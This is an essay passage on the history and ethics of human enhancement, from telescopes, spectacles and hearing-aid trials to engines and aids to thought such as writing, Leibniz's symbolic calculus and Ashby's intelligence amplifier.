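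A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, without making sound louder. A processor worn behind the ear splits the sound from a microphone into bands of pitch and measures how strong each band is from moment to moment. It sends these measurements by radio to a receiver under the scalp. The receiver passes electrical pulses to a row of electrodes, commonly between 12 and 22, that a surgeon has threaded into the cochlea. Each electrode stimulates the nerve fibres near it. Electrodes near the entrance of the cochlea carry the high bands and those farther in carry the low bands, which roughly matches where the nerve normally receives those pitches.

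An ordinary cochlear implant replaces the ear's hair cells and relies on the auditory nerve and the brain for the rest. Its couple of dozen electrodes are a crude substitute for thousands of hair cells. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room, but melodies are hard because neighbouring notes excite much the same nerve fibres. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon, 2014) mentions an implant with wires to the brain stem, which surgeons use when the auditory nerve doesn't work.

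### Instruments that translate

A telescope extends sight using light the eye already responds to. Magnification cannot make X-rays visible, because the retina does not respond to them. Instruments that detect such signals have to convert them into something a person can see or hear.

An X-ray picture is a shadow in shades of grey, because bone absorbs more of the rays than flesh does and fewer reach the plate behind it. An infrared camera measures the radiation that warm objects give off, at wavelengths around 20 times that of green light, and displays each temperature as a colour. Medical ultrasound uses sound at several million vibrations a second, far above the human hearing limit of about 20,000. The probe sends a pulse into the body and times the echoes. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 130 millionths of a second has travelled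 20 centimetres in total and comes from a depth of 10 centimetres. The machine plots many such depths side by side to form a picture.

When an instrument turns a signal into a picture, it follows a rule that somebody chose, and the user has to know that rule. Hot things appear red in an infrared image because a designer chose that colour. If an ultrasound machine assumes the wrong speed of sound, every organ appears at the wrong depth, and nothing in the picture looks wrong. A bad lens, by contrast, tends to produce visible faults such as blur or coloured fringes. The distinction between the two kinds of instrument is not perfectly sharp, since the telephone also turned sound into an electrical signal, but it turned the signal back into sound for the listener.

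### The dispute over Jupiter's moons

On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars in a line beside Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. The next night all three were to the west. On the 10th, after a cloudy night, he could find only two, both to the east. On the 11th there were again two to the east, but farther from the planet, and one now looked much larger than the other. He concluded that they were bodies circling Jupiter, and two nights later, with the telescope on a steadier mount, he found a fourth. In the book he published in March, he reported more than sixty of their arrangements over 44 nights.

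Many who heard about the moons did not believe they existed. Cesare Cremonini, a philosopher at Padua, refused to look, reportedly because he feared it would give him a headache. Others looked and said they could not see what Galileo was talking about, according to History Today's *Galileo's Telescopes*. In April Galileo showed the moons for two nights in Bologna, where the guests included the astronomer Giovanni Magini and his assistant Martin Horky. Both held that the moons were an optical illusion, according to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*.

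Sceptics had some reason to doubt what early telescopes showed. The instruments had a narrow field of view, and their images had coloured fringes and blurred edges. Horky wrote that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly objects but badly on the sky, where fixed stars appeared double, and he was probably right about the stars. If the telescope could make one star look like two, it might also have produced the stars seen beside Jupiter.

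Historians have disagreed about why the doubters did not accept Jupiter's moons. Some treat them as merely stubborn. Others think that seeing the moons took special skill, or a prior belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. The historian Biagioli offers a simpler explanation in *Replication or Monopoly?*, that the doubters did not look for long enough. One evening shows only bright dots, and it takes several to see that they go round the planet. His best evidence is Horky's own report of two spots near Jupiter on 24 April and four on the 25th. Galileo's private log records the same arrangements on both nights, so Horky had evidently seen what Galileo saw and drawn a different conclusion. This explanation doesn't cover every doubter, since Magini had poor eyesight and may have seen nothing, but Horky's report is hard to reconcile with the idea that disbelief kept people from seeing the moons.

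Galileo made his discoveries harder to check than necessary. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals but withheld them from astronomers who might make the next discovery before him. Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician, had endorsed him in print without having seen Jupiter's moons. When Kepler asked for a telescope, Galileo made excuses, and Kepler eventually used one that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne.

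Others checked Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons anyway. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no training in optics, built his own telescope and saw them in May. Kepler followed in late August and September, and Thomas Harriot saw them in England in October. The Jesuit mathematicians in Rome, who had no stake in proving that the Earth moves, used instruments from Santini and from one of their students. They were still unsure after a few nights, but two weeks of daily observations persuaded them, and they confirmed the moons to Galileo on 17 December. By Biagioli's count, the dispute lasted nine months, including two when Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe.

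Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, argued in 1611 that repeated observations could show whether the telescope itself was producing the four stars. If it were, the same glass pointed in the same way at the same planet ought to produce the same pattern each time. The pattern changed from night to night, so the cause had to lie outside the telescope. Galileo made the same point by promising 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and not around others.

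### Checking a lens with ordinary eyes

In April 1611, guests at a banquet in Rome used Galileo's telescope to look at Jupiter's moons. They also used it to look at an inscription on a building three miles away, according to Philosophy of Science Portal's *April 14th, 1611...the word "telescope* (2009). Anyone who doubted the telescope could go to the building and read the inscription.

A person with normal eyesight can check a telescope by walking up to what it shows. A letter 1 centimetre high, 100 metres away, spans about a third of an arcminute, and a person with normal sight needs about five arcminutes to read it. Through a telescope that magnifies 20 times, it spans nearly seven. The observer writes down what the letter seems to be, then walks up to it. From 1 metre away it spans 34 arcminutes, so the observer can easily read it without the telescope and compare the two readings.

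Galileo described a simple test of a telescope's magnification. He told readers to draw two circles, one 20 times as wide as the other, fix both to a wall, and look at the small one through the telescope with one eye and at the large one directly with the other. If the telescope magnifies 20 times, the circles look the same size.

In Rome in the 1660s, judges compared telescopes by the rival makers Giuseppe Campani and Eustachio Divini by having people read printed sheets from a distance, with letters that got smaller line by line. Museo Galileo explains that the organisers scrambled lines from Dante, Petrarch and Ariosto into nonsense to prevent fraud, since a reader who recognised a verse could recite the part he couldn't see. The catalogue note to the Royal Society's *Paper, account of Signor Campani's new optick glasses [telescopes] and their effects* records that a round in December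 1664 settled nothing. The method was sound, but both sides had interfered. Campani's brother had recorded the telescopes as shorter than they were, and Divini had added a candle to the lighting.

Testing a telescope on Earth proves less about how it performs on the sky. Horky accepted that the telescope worked on buildings, and followers of Aristotle held that the heavens were made of different stuff and need not obey the same rules. Nobody could travel to Jupiter to check, but astronomers could test what they saw by predicting it. In 1612 Galileo published the orbital periods of Jupiter's moons, with values very close to modern ones. Anyone who had those periods and a few past positions could calculate where the moons should be on a later date and then look. It is hard to see how a flaw in the lens could make moons appear where they were predicted to be.

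Toon describes a dispute among philosophers about how far this trust should extend. Bas van Fraassen counts Jupiter's moons as observable because a person who travelled close enough would see them with bare eyes. Nobody can get close enough to a microbe for that, so he prefers to suspend judgment about it and to treat the microscope as a machine that makes images, much as rain and sunlight make a rainbow that everyone can see but nobody can touch. Realists reply that the microscope has widened what people can observe. The realist Ian Hacking pointed to the tiny lettered grids that microscopists use to keep track of a specimen. A technician draws the grid at full size and shrinks it by photography until it is invisible, and the microscope then shows the same lettered grid. Van Fraassen can still say that this shows only that microscopes are reliable for grids, but it would be strange if a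 microscope showed every letter correctly and gave a false image of microbes in the next square.

Technicians test translating instruments in a similar way. They use an ultrasound machine to scan a block of gel containing wires at known depths and check whether the image shows the wires in the right places. They point an infrared camera at a plate whose temperature they have measured with a thermometer. To test a cochlear implant, a tester needs only ordinary hearing and a list of words to read aloud for the user to repeat.

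These checks are less reliable near the limit of what an instrument can resolve. In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported fine straight lines on Mars, and over the next three decades other observers also saw and mapped them. They repeated their observations and compared instruments, as the Jesuits had done. But many were straining to see detail their telescopes could barely separate, and the eye tends to join such faint patches into lines. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through a larger telescope near Paris and saw irregular patches where others had reported lines. Some astronomers went on defending the lines until the Mariner 4 spacecraft flew past Mars in 1965 and photographed craters.

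## Why these enhancements were counted as benefits

Most people who bought spectacles found the benefit obvious, because they could now read a page that had been a blur. The written arguments for such instruments came from philosophers, who wanted more of them than anyone had yet built.

### Bacon, Descartes and Hooke on instruments

Francis Bacon argued in *The New Organon* (1620) that neither the hand nor the understanding can do much unaided, and that the understanding needs tools as much as the hand does. Tools for the hand move or guide it, and tools for the mind would supply it with suggestions or warnings. In his preface he imagined men trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more men, then pick out the strongest, then train everyone's muscles, and any onlooker would think them mad. He thought scholars did much the same when they relied on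 more people, on clever individuals or on logic, which he compared to athletic training.

The mental instrument Francis Bacon had in mind was a method for collecting and comparing observations, not a machine, but he saw helping the intellect as continuous with helping the arm. The comparison is weaker than he made it look. Men hauling an obelisk can see whether it has moved, but a scholar whose method has misled him may feel just as he would if it had worked.

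René Descartes opened his *Optics* (1637) by ranking inventions that strengthen sight among the most useful possible, because he considered sight the noblest sense. According to McDonough, in *Descartes’ Dioptrics*, Descartes held that good vision depends on the objects, on inner organs such as the nerves and brain, and on outer organs, which included anything people can place between the eye and the object. He concentrated on the outer organs. He therefore treated a lens as part of the apparatus of seeing, as Brey later did. He also guessed that microscopes might prove more useful than telescopes, because they would show how the small parts of animals and plants fit together. He was arguably proved right in the late nineteenth century, when doctors began to trace diseases to particular bacteria.

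Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, gave the fullest statement of why such enhancements would be benefits in *Micrographia* (1665). He wrote that most things are too small, too large or too far away for the senses, and that people misperceive many of the things within reach. His remedy was "the adding of artificial Organs to the natural". He expected inventions to improve hearing, smell, taste and touch as well as sight, and claimed that somebody had already heard a whisper from a furlong (about 200 metres) away. His reasons were partly religious, since he believed that instruments could repair some of what humanity had lost through its own faults. On that view even healthy eyes are damaged, so there is no sharp line between correcting weak eyes and improving healthy ones.

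Hooke had practical aims as well. He wrote that the Royal Society's inquiries aimed at the pleasure of contemplative minds, "but above all, the ease and dispatch of the labours of mens hands". The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, records that he had earlier experimented with wind power and artificial ways of increasing human muscle power.

Hooke, an early advocate of artificial organs, also wanted to repair memory and reason, but he was more cautious about this. He called assisting judgment "the most hazardous Enterprize, and yet the most necessary", because knowledge can be too narrow or too unreliable, and correcting one fault may worsen the other. Someone trying to know more may end up believing things on weak evidence, while someone who demands perfect evidence may end up knowing very little. Hooke also asked readers not to rely on his own observations if later, impartial observers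 contradicted them.

### What trials of spectacles and hearing aids found

The first randomised trial of how reading glasses affect productivity at work came more than seven centuries after spectacles went on sale. *Effect of providing near glasses on productivity among rural Indian tea workers* (Reddy, Congdon and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, called PROSPER, which studied tea pickers in Assam aged 40 or older who had presbyopia, the loss of close vision with age. The trial randomly assigned 751 adults, most of them women, to work with or without near glasses, and the investigators did not know who was in which group, according to Drive SDGs, a research programme on spectacles and development. Glasses raised productivity, measured by the amount of tea picked, by 21.7% overall and by 31.6% among workers over 50, according to AOP's *Vision Correction improves Indian tea workers productivity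 and quality of life* (2018). The larger gain among older workers is consistent with how presbyopia develops, because the lens of the eye keeps stiffening with age.

Sehrin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *The effect on income of providing near vision correction to workers*, tested whether glasses also raise income. In their trial, THRIVE, fieldworkers with three days' training tested people's sight at home in 59 villages in Bangladesh. The researchers then randomly assigned 824 people aged 35 to 65, including farmers, weavers, grocers and tailors, to receive free reading glasses either immediately or eight months later. Most needed only weak lenses, with a median of 1 dioptre. Both groups began with a median income of $35.30 a month. Eight months later, the group with glasses reported a median of $47.10, about a third more than the group without, whose median was still $35.30.

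That figure is imprecise because people seem to have reported their income in round sums. At the trial's exchange rate of 85 taka to the dollar, the two medians are almost exactly 4,000 and 3,000 taka. When answers come in steps of a thousand, a median of 3,000 can rise by a third or not at all. The gap was smaller near the top, at about 12%. A quarter of the people with glasses reported more than about 9,000 taka, while a quarter of the others reported more than about 8,000. A comparison of income changes across the whole sample is more informative. The odds of being in a higher quarter of the range were 38% greater with glasses, and the data are compatible with anything from 6% to 78%.

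THRIVE is therefore decent evidence that glasses raise income, but poor evidence that they raise it by a third. The participants also knew whether they had glasses, and Sehrin and colleagues thought it unethical to give anyone fake ones, so they could not rule out a placebo effect on what people reported. PROSPER is stronger on this point because it weighed the tea that workers picked. Charities that promote or supply glasses took part in both trials, so more trials would be useful, though the charities' involvement is hardly a reason to dismiss these two.

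The evidence for hearing aids is more mixed. Frank Lin and colleagues tested whether treating hearing loss slows the decline of memory and thinking in old age in the ACHIEVE trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2023. They randomly assigned 977 people aged 70 to 84 to either hearing aids, with an audiologist's help, or a health education course. After three years, the two groups had declined by almost the same amount. About a quarter of the participants came from a long-running study of heart disease, and they were older and at greater risk of decline than the rest. Among them, thinking declined 48% more slowly with hearing aids than with health education.

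The researchers had planned to look at this subgroup, and a treatment can hardly prevent decline in healthy volunteers who barely decline in three years. But the trial found no significant effect in the whole sample, and a good result in a quarter of it is more a reason to run another trial than a finding to rely on. This doesn't cast doubt on hearing aids as a help with hearing, but it is less safe to infer a benefit from a device's mechanism when that benefit is further from what the device directly does.

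Spectacles plainly help the people who wear them, but centuries after their invention, many people who would benefit from them still have none. Sehrin and colleagues cite an estimate of 826 million people whose uncorrected presbyopia impairs close work, more than 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Yet *Up close and visible* reports that ready-made reading glasses cost less than a dollar to manufacture. It also reports lower coverage among women than among men.

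### Power and drudgery

No comparable trial exists for the steam engine or the electric motor, but a simple calculation shows why people wanted them. Lifting all the wood that one of Coulomb's porters carried up in a day took about 528,000 joules, or 0.15 kilowatt-hours. An electric hoist that wastes half its electricity would use 0.3 kilowatt-hours to do the same, which costs about 6 cents at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. The hoist also costs money, but people who can get one have an alternative to a day of exhausting labour.

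Machines also reduced unpaid work. *Engines of Liberation* (2005), by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, cites a 1940s test by the US agency that brought electricity to farms. A farm wife took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with an electric washer. With the washer, she also walked about a tenth as far, mostly because she no longer had to carry the water.

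The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines shortened housewives' working week less than people expected, because families began to own more clothes and wash them more often, and because housewives took over work that servants, laundries and other family members had done. Households still got cleaner clothes and lighter work, and few people who have carried water for a living would consider being freed from it a minor benefit.

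### Spectacles and literacy as precedents

Philosophers who debate human enhancement use the word more broadly than Brey does. *The Subject of Enhancement* (Meacham 2015) quotes Allen Buchanan's definition of an enhancement as any human action that improves a capacity people normally have or produces a new one. This includes writing as well as drugs and gene editing. Buchanan argues that the harshest criticisms of drugs that improve thinking apply to enhancement of any kind, so anyone who accepts them must also take a very poor view of literacy, institutions and the agrarian revolution. John Harris makes a similar argument about spectacles and binoculars in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007). If people may improve their sight with glass, he sees no principle that forbids them to improve it by other means.

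This argument works well against objections to enhancement in general. It gives much less support to any particular enhancement, because an objection may be sound for one technology and not for another. For example, people need to weigh the side effects of a brain implant more carefully than those of learning the alphabet.

Harris also comes close to making enhancements good by definition, because he argues that a change that did people no good would not enhance them. Meacham points out the problem with defining the word by overall well-being, which is that the definition already settles whether enhancement is ethical. He prefers to identify which capacity has changed and then ask whether the change helps the person flourish. For example, someone whose improved memory only makes them miserable has gained in one measurable function but is worse off overall.

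Michael Sandel objects to enhancement in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), mainly to parents designing their children and athletes altering their bodies. He thinks the drive to master human nature keeps people from seeing that their talents are largely gifts. If people could choose their talents, he expects they would become less humble and carry more responsibility for how they turn out, and the lucky would feel less obliged to help others. He does not object to medicine that restores health, so his argument does not apply to spectacles.

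A defender of Buchanan can reply that the plough and the printing press also came from a desire for mastery. It is hard to say whether they made people less humble, but they did not abolish solidarity, since the countries with the most machines and readers also built public pensions and health insurance. Sandel would have to reply that these tools did not change people's own gifts. That is probably their main disagreement, and it means that Sandel's argument applies poorly to telescopes and engines, because nobody mistakes them for personal merit.

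In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what human beings can already reach, and rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. He thinks an ability is valuable partly for its results and partly for the experience of using it, and that the value of the experience depends on its human scale. Someone who could run a marathon in ten minutes would finish sooner, but the run would have little in common with the race that other runners train for, understand and admire.

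A telescope that gathers two million times as much light as the eye is about as radical as anything could be, judged only by the size of the enhancement, yet astronomers do not seem any less human for using it. The telescope stays outside the astronomer, who still wonders, measures and argues. Agar's worry therefore applies to tools only when they change what people still do themselves, and then the important question is how many of a person's activities the tool takes over.

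### Gains for everyone and gains in rank

In 2008 Speedo sold a full-body swimsuit, the LZR Racer, that compressed the swimmer, added buoyancy and reduced drag. The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans* records that 23 of the 25 swimmers who broke world records at that year's Olympics wore it, and that the sport's governing body later banned it. If everyone had kept wearing the suit, everyone would have swum faster and roughly the same people would have won. Economists use the term "positional good" for something whose value depends on how a person stands relative to others. Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

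Reading glasses are nearly the opposite, since one person's glasses do not worsen anyone else's sight. It is less clear whether the extra income they bring comes at other people's expense. The two groups in the THRIVE trial lived in the same villages, so a tailor who could thread a needle again may have won customers from a tailor still waiting for glasses. Any sales that moved between them would count twice in the comparison, as a gain for one and a loss for the other, although the village was no richer. The median income of the group without glasses did not fall, which is mildly reassuring, but the trial could not settle whether sales had moved in this way.

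The same instrument can produce both sorts of gain. In August 1609 Galileo offered his telescope to the rulers of Venice as a way to spot enemy ships about two hours earlier than a lookout could with the naked eye. That advantage would last only until the enemy had telescopes too. A few months later he turned the telescope on Jupiter, and what he learned put no one at a disadvantage.

Meacham notes that reading brought considerable influence and power where few people could read, while in a literate society people need it for ordinary life and illiteracy is an impairment. Reading also becomes more useful as others learn it, because there are more people to write to and more things to read.

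Intelligence seems to bring a similar mix of benefits. Bostrom (2006), in *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, values cognitive ability because people need it to use their other resources, and cites evidence that higher intelligence promotes health and wealth, though little evidence that it makes people happier. Better health benefits a person regardless of how healthy others are, while winning a job that somebody else would have got is mostly a gain in rank.

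Enhancements that raise a person's rank also put pressure on people who would rather do without them. The Hastings Center argues that in most societies people are less likely to have an enhancement imposed on them than to have little choice once their competitors have adopted it. A swimmer in 2008 who disliked the suit had to wear it or lose, and navies had faced the same choice with the telescope for four hundred years.

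### Who bore the costs

Technology that enhances human strength can be used to harm people as well as to do useful work. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim machine guns, artillery and modern rifles killed about 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 of its own men. Every weapon there enhanced or replaced some human power very effectively.

Machines also injured the people who worked with them. In the year to June 1889, nearly 2,000 American railway workers died on the job and about 20,000 were injured, many while standing between wagons to couple them by hand. Congress responded in 1893 by requiring automatic couplers and power brakes. Cars have killed many more people than railways have, and the World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year.

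Craftsmen lost their livelihoods to machines that did their work more cheaply. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 10,000 by 1860. Cloth became cheaper for everyone, including the poor, but the weavers' wages fell for years, and many were too old to start again in another trade.

Instruments that sharpen the senses let people watch and listen to others who have not agreed to it. Police in the United States tapped telephones for decades before the Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that they generally needed a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed an infrared camera at a man's house without his consent, and it picked up heat from the walls that suggested he was growing marijuana under lamps. The Court held that this was a search and also needed a warrant.

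Dependence is a drawback that develops more slowly. Meacham observes that people often adopt one enhancement to meet demands that an earlier one created. He gives his own spectacles as a possible example, since the spread of reading probably helped to make weak eyes a problem. Cars let people live far from work, and towns then spread until many people could not manage without a car. Illich calculated in the 1970s that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving, parking and earning the money for his car, to travel 7,500 miles. That is less than 5 miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The calculation is a little unfair because it ignores where the car lets him go and whom he can carry, but it does show how much of the time a car saves can go into keeping it.

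### Whether only the winners call it a benefit

The people who judge old technologies are the ones who lived to use them, and their judgments leave out those killed at Omdurman and the weavers displaced by machines. Tools also shape the world in which people judge them, so a driver in a suburb without buses will naturally call the car indispensable. People also forget failures. Someone listing past inventions will think of the plough and the telescope before the ones that people tried and gave up, so the belief that tools have usually been good for us partly reflects which tools come to mind.

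This is a serious objection, but it does not hit every case equally. A randomised trial is designed to get round it. The researchers choose the measure in advance, follow the people without glasses as carefully as the people with them, and would have had to report a failure, as Lin and colleagues did for hearing aids. People who lack the tools also tend to want them. In a submission to REF 2021, the British assessment of university research, 95% of the PROSPER workers who received glasses said that they would pay for them. (Saying so is cheaper than paying, but these were poor people who had tried the product at work.)

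The judgment that these enhancements were benefits is safest where the person who gains also bears the burdens, as with spectacles. It is weaker for engines, whose gains were enormous but whose burdens often fell on other people, and for weapons it depends almost entirely on who is judging. The argument from the past should therefore rest on a more modest premise than usual. Tools that extended human powers have mostly benefited the people who used them for their own purposes, and have often, but by no means always, benefited others too.

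### Where the four conditions come from

A tea picker's new glasses meet all four conditions on which the benefit of older tools may have depended. She still decides which leaves to pick, so the extra sight serves a purpose she already had. If the lenses are wrong, she knows within a minute and takes them off. The glasses only focus light, so her skill is as useful as before, and probably more so. People design better glasses, and they can ask her what was wrong with the old ones.

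The four conditions explain why tools served their users, but they do not guarantee that a technology is good for people in general. A Maxim gun meets all four, because its gunner chooses the target, sees what happens, supplies everything except the rate of fire, and relies on an engineer to build a better gun. Not every older technology met the conditions, and it would be unfair to count only those that did.

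A landmine is a hard case for the condition that a person sets the aim. Someone decides once, when burying it, to stop enemy soldiers, but it can go off under a farmer thirty years later, at a moment nobody chose and for a purpose nobody still has. This takes only a trigger and a long delay, not intelligence. After a great many people had lost legs, governments responded by clearing minefields and agreeing a 1997 treaty that bans the weapon among the countries that have joined it.

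What people saw through early microscopes was already hard to check. The Huntington's *Micrographia* explains that the images were distorted even in focus and took great expertise to interpret. But others could at least build a microscope and look for themselves. The X-ray machines that many shoe shops used from the 1920s to the 1950s show that people can sometimes check the benefit they wanted without being able to check the harm. Customers put their feet into a wooden cabinet and saw the bones of their toes inside the new shoes, so they could check the fit. Neither they nor the shop assistant who stood beside the machine all day could see or feel the radiation. Physicists measured it with instruments, and regulators then banned the machines.

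Like every machine of its time, the power loom could do only some of what people can do, but that included nearly everything a weaver was paid for. He could still sing, farm or raise children, but those abilities did little for his wages, and he benefited from cheap cloth mainly as a customer. How well a tool meets this condition therefore depends on whose capacities are in question, because a machine that leaves plenty for people in general to do may still leave a particular worker with no skill he can sell.

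The accurate lathe did not quite fit the condition that a tool does not design its successor, since it made the key part of the next lathe, although people still had to remove its errors. Living tools fit the condition even less well. In 1935 officials in Queensland brought in about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads ate few of the beetles, but they bred, spread across northern Australia and poisoned the native animals that tried to eat them. Nobody has yet found a way to remove them. Biologists later found that toads at the leading edge had evolved longer legs and were advancing several times as fast as the early generations. Toads do not design anything, but each generation came from the last without anyone choosing its features, and the features that helped toads spread became more common.

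## Writing, calculation and computers as aids to thought

People have used aids to thought for more than five thousand years. These are artifacts that store, display or manipulate information for a thinker. Clay tablets, abacuses, printed tables and computers all let people think in ways they could not manage unaided, and hardly anybody would now give them all up. They provide the best argument that enhanced intelligence continues the pattern of earlier enhancements, because they add to the powers of the mind, as AI does. The history of engines and lenses alone would be weak evidence about what to expect from AI, because those technologies add to other powers.

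### Plato's complaint about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (around 370 BCE), Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his inventions to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is not the one to judge whether an invention will help its users. He expects people to rely on written marks and stop exercising their memories. He also says they will read many things without a teacher and seem to know a great deal while knowing very little.

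Socrates adds that writing cannot answer questions. A reader who asks what it means gets only the same words again, and the author is usually not there to correct a misreading. Socrates does see one good use for writing, as a way for someone who already understands a subject to keep reminders for old age.

Thamus was probably right that people remember less when they expect to look things up. New Scientist describes a 2018 study of people who photographed objects in a museum, and concludes that they had in effect relied on their phones instead of their memories. But the loss mattered less than he feared, because writing also does things that memory does badly. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses for centuries, and their successors found cycles in the records that would have been very hard to find from memory. Writing can also help people memorise. At the start of the dialogue, Phaedrus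 is trying to learn a speech by heart from a written copy that he has hidden under his cloak.

Socrates's worry that readers would seem wise without being wise has held up better. People still skim a book and think they understand its subject. His complaint that writing can't answer questions doesn't apply to a conversational AI system. But such a system may worsen the false appearance of knowledge, because a reader can collect fluent answers on any subject without knowing which are right.

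### Leibniz's instrument of reason

Bacon had wanted tools for the understanding, and half a century later the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to design one that worked like arithmetic. In a preface of 1678 or 1679, Leibniz predicted that it would increase the power of the mind "much more than optical lenses helped our eyes". The tool, which he called the universal characteristic, would be a language of symbols in which every idea had a number, so that people could settle arguments by calculating. He thought a few chosen people could complete it in five years.

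In notes from April 1679, Leibniz gave each idea a positive and a negative number, and multiplied the numbers of simple ideas to get those of a compound one. He let "animal" be +13 and −5, and "rational" be +8 and −7. Man is traditionally defined as a rational animal, so "man" becomes +104 (13 × 8) and −35 (5 × 7). Anyone can then confirm that every man is an animal without thinking about men or animals, because 104 is exactly divisible by 13 and 35 by 5. The method can also be used to detect a contradiction. If "rational" had been +10 and −7, "man" would be +130 and −35. Both are divisible by 5, which would mean that the idea included and excluded the same thing.

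Leibniz had made these numbers up to show the method. He admitted that he could not yet supply the true ones, and he eventually set the project aside. To give "justice" its number, somebody must first work out what justice consists of. This is harder than the calculation, and it is what most philosophical arguments about justice are about.

Leibniz's explanation of why arithmetic works so well has lasted better than his project of building a symbolic language for reasoning. In *The True Method*, a draft from about 1677, he observed that anyone can expose a false result in mathematics with pen and paper, whereas experiments in physics are difficult and expensive, and in metaphysics they are impossible without a miracle. He wanted symbols largely so that people could check one another's reasoning, and imagined saying to a doubter, "Let us calculate, Sir".

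Leibniz also assumed that such a tool could hardly do harm. He wrote that any other gift may leave people worse off, but correct reasoning "can only be for the good". This is hard to believe, because the tool would improve people's reasoning without improving their aims, so it would also help a swindler cheat people.

Louis Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (1901, English translation 2012), stresses that the characteristic, Leibniz's proposed system of symbols, would replace reasoning as well as assist it. Once every idea has a symbol, the reasoner can forget what the symbols mean and follow the rules. Couturat asks whether reason then gives way to "a blind mechanism". He reports Leibniz's reply that every long argument already works like this. Nobody who uses the multiplication table thinks about what seven sevens are. If that is right, people were handing over steps of their thinking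 long before anyone built a computer, and they did it to think further.

### One multiplication, done several ways

Leibniz gave the example of 1,677 × 365, which is 612,105. He pointed out that nobody would work this out by putting 1,677 small stones into each of 365 heaps and counting them all. At one stone a second, the count alone would take 170 hours, or about three weeks of eight-hour days.

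A person multiplying 1,677 by 365 mentally might first multiply 1,677 by 300 to get 503,100. She has to remember that number while she works out that 60 times 1,677 is 100,620. She then adds the two to get 603,720, and has to remember this while she works out that 5 times 1,677 is 8,385. Each step is easy, but most people fail because they forget one number while working on another.

A person multiplying 1,677 by 365 on paper can write down the intermediate results instead of remembering them. Positional numerals, in which a digit's place shows whether it counts units, tens or hundreds, also make the powers of ten easy to handle. To multiply by 60, she multiplies by 6 and writes the result one place further to the left. The whole problem breaks down into twelve products of single digits, such as 7 × 5, which she knows by heart, and the carrying and adding that join them. She still does every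 multiplication and addition herself. In Roman numerals the problem is MDCLXXVII times CCCLXV, and the layout helps much less. The Romans used counting boards. Couturat reports that when a friend complained that new notations only made the sciences more difficult, Leibniz replied that people could have said the same of Arabic numerals when they replaced Roman ones.

Leibniz also mentions a quick check called casting out nines. The person adds up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. For 1,677 times 365, the first number gives 21 and then 3, and the second gives 14 and then 5. Multiplying 3 by 5 gives 15, which reduces to 6. The digits of the product, 612,105, also add up to 15 and reduce to 6, so the answer passes. The check works because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. A random wrong answer still passes about one time in nine.

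Logarithms removed the multiplication. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Since 100 × 1,000 is 100,000, whose logarithm is 5, people can multiply numbers by adding their logarithms. John Napier published the first tables in 1614, and ten years later Henry Briggs published the base-ten logarithms of 30,000 numbers to 14 decimal places. With a simpler five-place table, the person looks up 3.22453 for 1,677 and 2.56229 for 365, adds them to get 5.78682, and looks for the number with that logarithm. The nearest entry gives 612,100, which is wrong by less than one part in 100,000. She has done only one addition and three searches because people like Briggs did the hard calculations years earlier, and she has to trust that neither they nor the printer made a mistake.

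On a calculator the same problem takes nine key presses. The person chooses the numbers and the operation, and if she is careful she also judges the answer. Rounding the problem to 1,700 × 360 gives 612,000, so a result of 61,210 would look wrong. But if she types 356 instead of 365, the calculator displays 597,012, which is close enough to pass a rough estimate. It also passes casting out nines, because 356 and 365 have the same digits. The surest way to find the mistake is to check the numbers she typed.

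### Plans to amplify the intellect

By the 1950s computers could perform millions of such steps, and several researchers asked whether machines could add to intelligence in general. They had different ideas about what the person would still do.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. Intelligence tests, for example, mostly measure how well people select. Selection can be measured in yes-or-no choices. Each choice halves the possibilities, so about 20 are enough to pick one item out of a million. A machine can do far more selecting than the person who starts it. Ashby cited a precedent from biology, where genes produce a brain that becomes something better than the genes could have specified in detail.

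Someone who has forgotten the six-digit combination to her safe can supply only the criterion for success, which is that the door opens. A machine can then find the combination by trying the million possibilities. This is an easy case because she can see at once whether the machine has succeeded. In another paper of 1956, Ashby imagined applying the same method to a whole economy, with people listing the conditions a good outcome must satisfy, such as low unemployment and a minimum income for each family. A machine might satisfy every condition on that list by means that nobody had thought to rule out. People set the goal for Ashby's amplifier but it chooses the steps, so it resembles an AI agent much more than a calculator.

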